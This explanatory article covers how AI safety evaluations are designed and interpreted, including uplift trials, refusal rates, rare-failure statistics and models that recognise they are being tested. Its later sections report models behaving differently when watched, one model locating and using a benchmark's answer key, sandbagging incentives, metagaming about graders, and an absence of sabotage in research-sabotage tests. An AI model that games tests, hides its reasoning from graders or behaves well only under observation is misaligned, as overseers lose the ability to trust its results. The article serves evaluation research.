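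Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the results of the written tests differed from those in the laboratory. Beginners often can't ask precise questions or notice a wrong answer, as experts can. On the DNA task, the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the volunteers who used them requested the correct materials no more often than those who didn't. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. The volunteers may also have used the models badly. About 40% never uploaded an image, although those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

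Written tests are still useful. They are quick enough to run on every new model, and a model that couldn't answer basic questions about viruses would be unlikely to help anyone make one. A high score shows that knowledge is no longer the obstacle, but it doesn't show whether the remaining obstacles would stop a beginner. The trial measures those obstacles directly, but only for its own volunteers, tasks and models. It provided the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it did not test skilled attackers, who might get much more out of the same models.

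The models in the trial were also old by the time the results appeared. Most were from the first half of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only partway through. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The trial gives good reason to doubt that an expert-level score in mid-2025 meant expert-level help for a beginner, but it does not show that models released since then are harmless.

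### Refusals and single questions

Similar problems affect tests of how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model turns down. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations, argues that a safety test should measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. A model can have a high refusal rate and still respond in ways that make harm more likely. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes the paper's example of a person in crisis who asks about suicide. A model that refuses every such question gets a perfect score but fails to offer support or direct the person to human help.

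Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. Suppose evaluators give two models 100 harmful requests and 100 legitimate ones about computer security. One model refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 40 of the legitimate ones, while the other refuses 93 and 5. The first scores two points better on harmful requests, but it is much less useful to people who defend hospitals from attack. Whether the two points justify that loss depends on how bad the second model's extra harmful answers are, so evaluators also need to grade severity.

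Single-prompt tests can also miss danger because people who want harmful information often ask for it gradually. According to an Anthropic engineering guide, these tests were the main way to evaluate early language models. Business Standard reports an example from the November paper in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless unless it is read with the rest of the conversation. A single-prompt test measures whether a model recognises an openly harmful request, which is a different skill from noticing harmful intent that emerges over a conversation.

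Anthropic's remedy is to have another AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says, so conversations can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This rule makes sense when one bad answer is enough to cause harm, but longer conversations give the model more chances to fail, as the longer runs did in PropensityBench. Evaluators who want to know whether gradual persuasion matters therefore need to compare the results with conversations of the same length in which the user doesn't escalate.

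Grading long conversations by hand is slow, so developers often use another model as the judge. These judges may favor longer answers or models from the same company, and may pass a response that contains harmful information because it also contains a warning. Anthropic advises developers to check automatic grades against those of human experts. In separate criteria for good evaluations, it also recommends splitting a complicated property into parts that a judge can pass or fail one at a time. For the romance scam, a judge could record separately whether the model noticed the deception and whether it supplied a usable script.

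### Building a test back from the harm

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by starting from a threat model, as *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends with examples from cybersecurity. If beginners can already get stolen passwords but get lost inside the hospital's network, even a high score on a test of password theft is little evidence that the assistant makes them more dangerous.

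They should then write down which results would change their decision, and why. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that developers usually fail to explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety, especially for biological threats and hacking. A reason written in advance is harder to adjust after a disappointing score, and it gives outsiders something specific to dispute, such as the assumption that beginners get lost inside computer networks.

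A model's score is more informative when compared with a human baseline, provided the people in the baseline match the threat. To test whether a model could replace a skilled hacker, evaluators should compare it with skilled hackers who have the same tools and enough time. To test whether it helps beginners, they should compare beginners who have the model with beginners who have only a search engine. A model that beats experts on an exam has passed the first test, at least for exam questions, but evaluators learn little from that result about how much it would help beginners.

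Reading transcripts is an easy way to find out what produced a score. Evaluators should read failures, which may be refusals, broken tools or correct answers that a faulty check rejected. They should also read successes, because a leaked answer and an honest solution can get the same mark. If evaluators read 30 randomly chosen successes and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of all successes involve cheating, assuming they would recognise it. Ruling out a share of 1% with the same confidence would require reading about 300 and finding no cheating.

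Trials with people give the most direct evidence about the last link, but they need to be larger or better designed than the one by Hong and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in that trial. They could instead run a pilot study to find tasks that more beginners can finish, and measure progress step by step, since partial progress was more informative than completion in that trial.

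Smaller exercises without a comparison group are faster but harder to interpret. thezvi quotes one that Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which teams, some of them experts, had 16 hours to produce written plans. For a task involving viruses that infect bacteria, graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that they couldn't have finished in time without the model, but such opinions are unreliable. In the laboratory trial, people without models became more convinced over time that a model would have helped them, while people with one became less convinced that it did.

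A developer can't run an eight-week laboratory trial for every release, but it could run one every year or two, give the same models the usual written tests, and see which scores best predict how much the models help people in the laboratory. It could then rely on the most predictive tests between trials, and replace any test whose scores keep rising while trial participants do no better.

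## Rare behaviour that a limited test does not show

A test can measure the right property and still be too small to reveal a failure. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure that happens once in a million queries will probably not appear in such a test, but after release it could happen thousands of times a day.

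### The rule of three

If a system passes every trial, its failure rate may be zero or merely small. Evaluators can calculate how large it could plausibly be. Let $p$ be the chance of failure in one trial. The chance of no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Evaluators usually take as their upper bound the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3.$$

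When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Evaluators who see no failure in $n$ trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$, meaning that a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, which people may want if a failure could kill someone, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

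The company's coding assistant might complete 10,000 test tasks without adding anything harmful. Its failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at 10 million uses a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. At a rate of one in a million, the test would find no failures 99% of the time, and the assistant would still fail about ten times a day.

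To show that the failure rate is below one in a billion, evaluators would need about 3 billion trials without a failure. At one cent each, these would cost $30 million, and someone would still have to check 3 billion results. Even that rate may be too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a scenario in which more than a billion users run agents continuously, so one-in-a-billion failures would still be common.

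### Why a clean result usually shows less

The rule assumes that evaluators draw their trials at random from real use. More often they write the prompts themselves, and the bound then applies only to the mix of situations those prompts cover.

The rule also assumes that trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. Suppose the assistant sabotages half of its attempts at one task in 100,000, such as those involving a particular old database, and behaves well on the rest. Evaluators choose 10,000 tasks and run each 100 times. There is a 90% chance that none of the tasks involves the old database, in which case all one million runs show no sabotage. If the evaluators count these as a million trials, the rule gives a bound of 3 in a million, or 30 failures a day, but the assistant would cause about 50. If they count 10,000 tasks instead, the bound is 3,000 failures a day,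 which is correct but much higher than the true figure.

Running each prompt only once causes a different problem, because a prompt that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 openly harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. They first took the single answer that each model produces when it always picks the likeliest next token, then sampled 10,000 answers to every request. These are the percentages of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

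| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe when judged on one answer per request, but the larger sample shows a clear difference between them. The models are small, so the percentages may not apply to leading systems. Another model judged which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never got a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of counting against the tested model. Olmo's low figure suggests the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

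Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Evaluators therefore need to sample many answers to each of many prompts, and 10,000 answers to each of 10,000 prompts would be 100 million answers.

### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail count treats all safe answers alike, although some prompts come much closer to producing a failure than others. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these near misses to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

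The researchers first measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behaviour. They can estimate it by sampling many answers and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, they can calculate the probability directly from the model, which takes much less computation.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method concentrates on those. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, and convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score that should then behave simply:

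$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. If $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$, the Gumbel assumption implies that, among the highest scores,

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

The researchers fit this straight line through the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ queries, they extend the line to $S=1/n$, where only one query in $n$ would score higher. The score there is $-(\ln n+b)/a$, which they convert back into a probability.

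Here is an invented example for a test of 1,000 queries. The first two rows are measurements, and the others come from extending the line:

| One query in | Has at least this chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Evaluators who took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. Based on the forecast, however, they should expect a million queries to include one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 15 tries.

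The same line also helps them forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when users send $n$ queries once each:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single query is especially risky. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests, then used small samples to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, they report that 72% were.

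The average error in those settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

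They also tried the method on misaligned actions, such as seeking power. They varied the standing instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it multiple-choice questions, though its answers may not reflect how it would act. The forecasts missed the highest probability of a bad choice by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when no instruction in the test has made the bad choice the more likely one, and in that case the method's advantage was modest, with an error of 14 points compared with 18 for the bell curve.

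### Where the forecast fails

The ten highest scores may be unrepresentative by chance, or they may come from the wrong kinds of task. If the assistant misbehaves only on tasks with the old database, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of containing none of them. The line then describes only the other tasks, however well it fits. The forecast will also be too low if the highest scores rise faster than the straight line, and too high if they level off.

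Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found such failures with real prompts. They took prompts labelled "toxic" from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and tried to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated only about eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Their mathematical analysis suggests that sampling noise usually makes the forecast slightly too high, so such consistent underestimates probably come from the shape of the tail or from kinds of prompt missing from the sample.

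The forecasts may also be less reliable over longer extrapolations. Jones and colleagues tested them across at most three orders of magnitude, because checking them at real scale would take millions to billions of queries. They argue that reaching billions would need only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic graph. But going from 1,000 queries to 10 billion extends the line by seven orders of magnitude, and a bend too slight to notice over three could matter a great deal over seven. The researchers also assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, which may not hold if attackers adapt to the model. And evaluators must know which behaviour to score, so the method cannot forecast a failure that nobody has thought of.

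Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that forecasts about it become more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", use the test to forecast the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst risk about as much as training directly against that risk did. The method looks promising for known dangers, but the training inputs presumably have to include the rare kind, so it would help little with a case the developer has never thought of, such as the old database.

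### Searching for failures

Evaluators can also look where failures are most likely. In red teaming, people or other models write prompts designed to make a system fail. Evaluators can search past conversations for user prompts that may have the same effect.

OpenAI's LASER method (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) uses logistic classifiers and reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and a logistic classifier is a simple program that estimates the probability that a text belongs to some category. The name suggests a loop in which a reasoning model grades some conversations, a classifier learns which others look similar to the bad ones, and the reasoning model grades those next. Such a loop would direct most of the expensive grading to conversations that are more likely to be bad.

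In another search, OpenAI had reasoning models look through past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then check whether ChatGPT had caused it. Conversations with worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. This signal is useful for finding common problems because nobody has to specify the failure in advance. It helps much less with very rare ones, because if one conversation in a million contains a violation, only about two in a million of the flagged conversations will.

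A failure found by searching shows that the system can fail in that way but not how often it does, because the searchers chose cases that looked suspicious. A classifier might flag 100,000 of the assistant's last 10 million tasks as suspicious. If evaluators read a random 1,000 of the flagged tasks and find 20 cases of sabotage, they can estimate that the flagged tasks contain about 2,000. That estimate doesn't cover the other 9.9 million tasks. If evaluators read a random 1,000 of those and find no sabotage, by the rule of three there could still be nearly 30,000 cases among the 9.9 million, so most of the uncertainty about the total comes from tasks that weren't flagged.

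An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can be aimed at the wrong place or get stuck before it finds the worst prompts. A search can also succeed by finding a prompt so strange that no user would ever send it.

### Getting a rate out of a search

Some methods make failures more common and then correct for having done so. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, compared early versions of them in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, for the simple case in which the rare event is a single token. One method, importance sampling, takes its samples from a different distribution and reweights them. Angell and colleagues use it by altering a model's internal activity to make it less safe, then sampling $k$ answers $x_i$ from the altered model. They estimate the original model's failure rate as

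$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 200 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as 1/200 of a failure. Twenty of them in 1,000 samples would give an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling of 1,000 answers would probably have found none.

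On their benchmarks, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for similar estimates. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that estimates can be wrong when the altered model hardly ever produces a failure that the original model does. A small sample from the altered model will usually miss such failures and give too low an estimate, while a sample that happens to include one may give far too high an estimate because that failure has an enormous weight. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the original model and regularly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

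Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones, so evaluators don't have to wait for the rare event to occur by itself. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that keeps the samples closest to the event, creates new ones near them, and repeats the process. If one in ten samples at each stage passes the next of four increasingly strict thresholds, the probability of passing all four is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000.

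In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this approach to find prompts that make models write extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method needs only a model's answers, so they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, they generated their prompts from random numbers, and they state that the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. To estimate that rate, evaluators would have to start from a distribution of prompts that resembles real use. The method can still show which of two models has the worse tail under the same conditions. All these methods also deliberately produce many failures, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn could be dangerous if the failures are severe.

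### Agents on long tasks

An agent that works for hours has many chances to fail in a single task. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, a run of 500 steps has about a 5% chance of at least one. But the steps of a run are rarely independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs back to the first fault and found that it occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. In 37 of 88 runs from one collection, the fault came before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. Because an early mistake can affect later steps, evaluators should count each whole run as one trial. If 500 runs of 200 steps each are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6% of runs, not 3 in 100,000 steps.

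This makes long tasks time-consuming to test. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 runs would take 30,000 runs without a failure, or 60,000 hours of work if each run lasted two hours. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo and Pan, 2026) lists the lack of adequacy metrics, which would measure how much testing is enough, as an open problem in testing agents.

Researchers have started to study the tail of agents' risk directly. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) assigns a risk cost to every step of a workflow and plots how often high costs occur. Its method of limiting these costs resulted in less tail risk than the comparison methods with each of four underlying models. The plotted curves help compare two versions of an agent, but they cover only what happened in the recorded runs. Schwarzer and Niekum applied extreme-value forecasting to an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding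 rare traps, a much simpler task than spending a day working on a company's software. Their training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14.

Developers still discover some of these failures while a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a long-running model failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access.

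Limiting access to a system also limits the harm from its failures when their rate is unknown. After 3,000 clean runs, the software company could be 95% confident that its assistant fails in fewer than 1 run in 1,000, if the test runs resemble real ones. If it then allowed only 100 runs a week, it could expect at most about one failure every ten weeks. Each clean week would add to the evidence and justify a little more use, as long as someone checked the runs closely enough to notice a failure.

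## Models that recognise a test

The rule of three holds only if a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. The coding assistant's 10,000 clean test tasks might have had unusually tidy instructions, invented company names and a file called grader.py. If the assistant recognises a test from such clues and behaves better as a result, another 10,000 clean tasks of the same kind would be weak evidence of how it behaves on the company's real code.

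Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure whether a model can tell tests from real use, whether it mentions that it is being tested, and whether it behaves differently as a result. A model could recognise every test without mentioning it, or mention a test and then do the task exactly as it would have anyway. Test results mislead only if the behaviour changes, but that is the hardest of the three to measure, so most published figures cover how well models recognise tests or how often they mention them.

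### Whether a model can tell

Researchers usually measure a model's ability to recognise a test by showing it a transcript and asking where it came from. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from 29 tests of capability or alignment and 333 meant to represent real use, mostly coding sessions and chats from public sources. After each transcript they asked closed questions, such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or from live use. Because different models respond best to different questions, they used a fifth of the transcripts to try every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20, and kept the combination that worked best for each model.

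A transcript's score $s$ is the share of questions to which the model answers "test". The researchers then calculate how often a test transcript scores higher than a real one, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{test}}>s_{\text{real}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{test}}=s_{\text{real}}).$$

A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The measure depends only on how the model ranks the transcripts, which is useful here because asking about tests may make a model more likely to answer "test" for any transcript.

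| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.87 |
| Four open-weight models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

All twelve models did much better than guessing, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Haiku is also smaller than Opus, so its lower score may be due as much to size as to age.

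The scores depend on how the researchers chose their transcripts. In a separate experiment, they had six models each judge real coding sessions from all six. Every judge rated the sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model had written a session explained about 11% of the variation in scores, although all the sessions were real. Including more of Claude's writing among the real transcripts could therefore make every judge look better at spotting tests. The collection of real transcripts also includes 20 red-team prompts, which people wrote to attack a model rather than for ordinary use.

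The models also differ in what they treat as a clue. One transcript contained a request for a financial spreadsheet and a note that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention of grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 classified the task as practical, on the grounds that real work gets reviewed too.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on awareness, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. A model could hide its ability by answering at random.

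### The task and its surroundings

A model can recognise a test from its surroundings, such as a fake-looking file system, or from the task itself. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to separate these two cues. They collected sessions in which staff at the UK AI Security Institute had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for their own work. They summarised the task in each session and ran it again in a simulation, where another model played the user and made up the computer's responses. They copied Claude Code's tools and memory management to make the simulation realistic.

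They then showed models a real session next to a simulated one and asked which came from a test. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. This suggests that the surroundings offered few clues. However, all the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from the model doing the judging, so the differences in style that Li and colleagues found could have affected the comparison. A model that does clearly worse than chance may also be detecting a difference but misidentifying which session is the test.

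Souly and colleagues also used the simulation for their main tests, in which a model helps with AI safety research and has opportunities to sabotage it. The models could still tell these sessions from real ones, often because the stakes were so high. The researchers think this may be partly unavoidable, since models rarely do such sensitive work in real life. They found no sabotage, but caution that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught.

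The software company could therefore learn a good deal from realistic tests about how the model behaves in ordinary coding, but less about how it behaves when given rare and dangerous opportunities. A task that involves the company's master password may look like a test, however convincing the surrounding files are.

### Why silence proves little

The simplest sign that a model is aware of a test is a remark that it may be in one. In the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the pre-release Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning and it wrote little outside it. Souly and colleagues also counted purely hypothetical remarks, and the models often went on to reason as if the situation were real.

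These rates vary greatly from test to test. Sonnet 4.5 showed such awareness in about 13% of Anthropic's own tests, half the lower figure from the sabotage scenarios, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. For the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives a rate of 1 or 2%, whereas Li and colleagues cite up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming. A rate is hard to interpret unless the developer also describes the test.

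A model may know it is being tested even if it rarely says so, because its written reasoning doesn't include everything that affects its answer, and training may have taught it to leave some things out. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* quotes UK AI Security Institute results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting only disclosures would have suggested that awareness had fallen by almost four-fifths. The 80% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistook real use for a test, since a model that called everything a test would identify every test correctly.

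A model may recognise a test without saying so, and researchers can look for signs of this in its internal activity. Anthropic developed a method called the natural language autoencoder, which describes that activity in words. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it to find signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in 16% of a test that gave the model a chance to do destructive things with code. In real Claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was below 1%.

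The contrast with real conversations is more informative than the 26% alone, because it suggests that the method doesn't find signs of tests everywhere. But the real conversations probably differed a lot from software problems, so a fairer comparison would use real coding sessions, as Souly and colleagues did. Descriptions of internal activity can also be wrong, so these rates are better evidence that models can recognise a test without saying so than of how often they do.

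Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model voices awareness of tests significantly more often than earlier models did. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grades, which the models do not always voice. A model that remarks on tests more often, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do, could be recognising more tests, or it could be more open about the ones it recognises, and that openness would help evaluators.

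### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model might behave better in tests it identifies as fake, but this wouldn't show that recognition caused the better behaviour, because the least convincing tests may also offer the weakest temptation to misbehave. To find out, researchers have to change whether the model recognises the test and keep everything else the same.

In their 2025 study of training against scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research edited a model's reasoning about whether it was being tested. Hobbhahn, of Apollo, describes two experiments. In one, the researchers removed passages in which the model had noted that it might be in a test, and covert misbehaviour rose. In the other, they took reasoning without such passages and inserted some that the model had written elsewhere, and covert misbehaviour fell.

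Since the scenarios stayed the same, this is good evidence that thoughts about tests affected what the model did. The effect was partial. Hobbhahn suggests that several considerations may have influenced the model at once, or that it may still have recognised some tests without saying so after the visible remarks were removed. If it did, the experiment would understate the effect.

Anthropic changed the internal activity of Sonnet 4.5 directly. Its researchers found that patterns associated with ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. They also found these patterns while the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. They then used activation steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern while the model is working. If $h$ is a list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at some point and $v$ is the pattern, suppression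 replaces $h$ with

$$h'=h-\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Transformer reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases behaved worse. Even so, it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognition of tests explained part of the model's improvement over those earlier models, but not all of it.

Anthropic doubts that the model was trying to fool anyone. It suspects that recognising a test brings the model's ethical principles to mind, much as people may drive more carefully when they see a police car. But it acknowledges that the results are a poorer guide to how the model behaves in real use, even if the cause is harmless.

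Suppression may also have done more than hide the test. A pattern for suspicious content may help a model notice a phishing email or a dishonest request. With that pattern suppressed, the model might behave worse because it was less wary in general, not because it thought the situation was real. Suppressing an unrelated pattern of the same strength would show whether steering alone makes the model behave worse. Researchers could check for lost wariness by testing whether the steered model still spots ordinary fraud.

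Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed from the unusual form of the questions that it was working on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web research. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount that the model then found the answer key and used it. Its score would have overstated its research skill. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also misbehave more in a test if it believes its actions there have no real consequences.

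Sometimes evaluators decide that they can't interpret the results. When Apollo Research examined early versions of Opus 4.6, it saw so much evaluation awareness that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo did not conclude that the model was misaligned, but it could not offer much reassurance either.

### Reasoning about the grader

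A model can adapt to its evaluators without deciding whether it is in a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) borrows the term "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose an action within it. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario. In one example, a model was told not to use code for a calculation. It considered doing so anyway, reasoned that someone might see the code run, and decided to obey.

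Such a model would follow the rule in training, in tests and in use as long as it expected someone to be watching. It might break the rule for a customer whose data the company doesn't store, if it inferred that nobody would review the logs. Even when it correctly recognises an alignment test, it may wrongly conclude that the graders want it to carry out a dangerous instruction rather than refuse.

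OpenAI traced this reasoning through the part of o3's training that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, before any safety training. During this part, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though it had never trained on them. It never wrote this in capability tests, but metagaming in the wider sense became more common in both kinds of test. OpenAI also ruled out the possibility that the model was simply writing more, because in one set of tests metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

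The researchers then varied the incentive. In one version, they told the model that it was in a test and that a score above a threshold would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to sandbag. In the other, a score below the threshold would prevent deployment. Reasoning about the test became significantly more common over training only in the first version. The model seems to have thought more about the test when it had something to gain from doing so.

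In many of the alignment tests, misconduct stayed high or increased while metagaming rose, so evaluators can't assume that a model that recognises a test will pass it.

OpenAI also compared the model from the end of this stage with the version it released after safety training. In tests with an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In tests where the model could falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the version of the test where high scores would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%.

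The drop in metagaming has two possible explanations, so the results for the falsified logs may be less of a success than they appear. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to keep its thoughts about the grader out of its written reasoning. OpenAI says it is still working on a way to tell these apart.

Metagaming also occurs in real use, though rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. The gap between these figures and the test results does not reliably measure how much the behaviour differs, because real conversations rarely offer a chance to falsify logs and the reviewers could count only metagaming that the models wrote down.

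### How much a clean result is worth

Evaluators can work out how much recognition weakens a clean result. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that a model has a hidden bad tendency. Let $q$ be the chance that a model with the tendency passes, and $c$ the chance that a model without it passes. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the tendency after a clean result is

$$P(\text{tendency}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)c}.$$

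Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 10% and $c$ is 95%, so that a good model fails 5% of the time through mistakes or bad grading. If a model with the tendency would pass only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability from 10% to about 2%. If it would pass 90% of the time because it usually recognises the test, the probability falls only to about 9.5%. The table also shows a middle case and the effect of a failure:

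| Chance that a model with the tendency passes | Probability of the tendency after a clean result | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 55% | 6.0% | 50% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |

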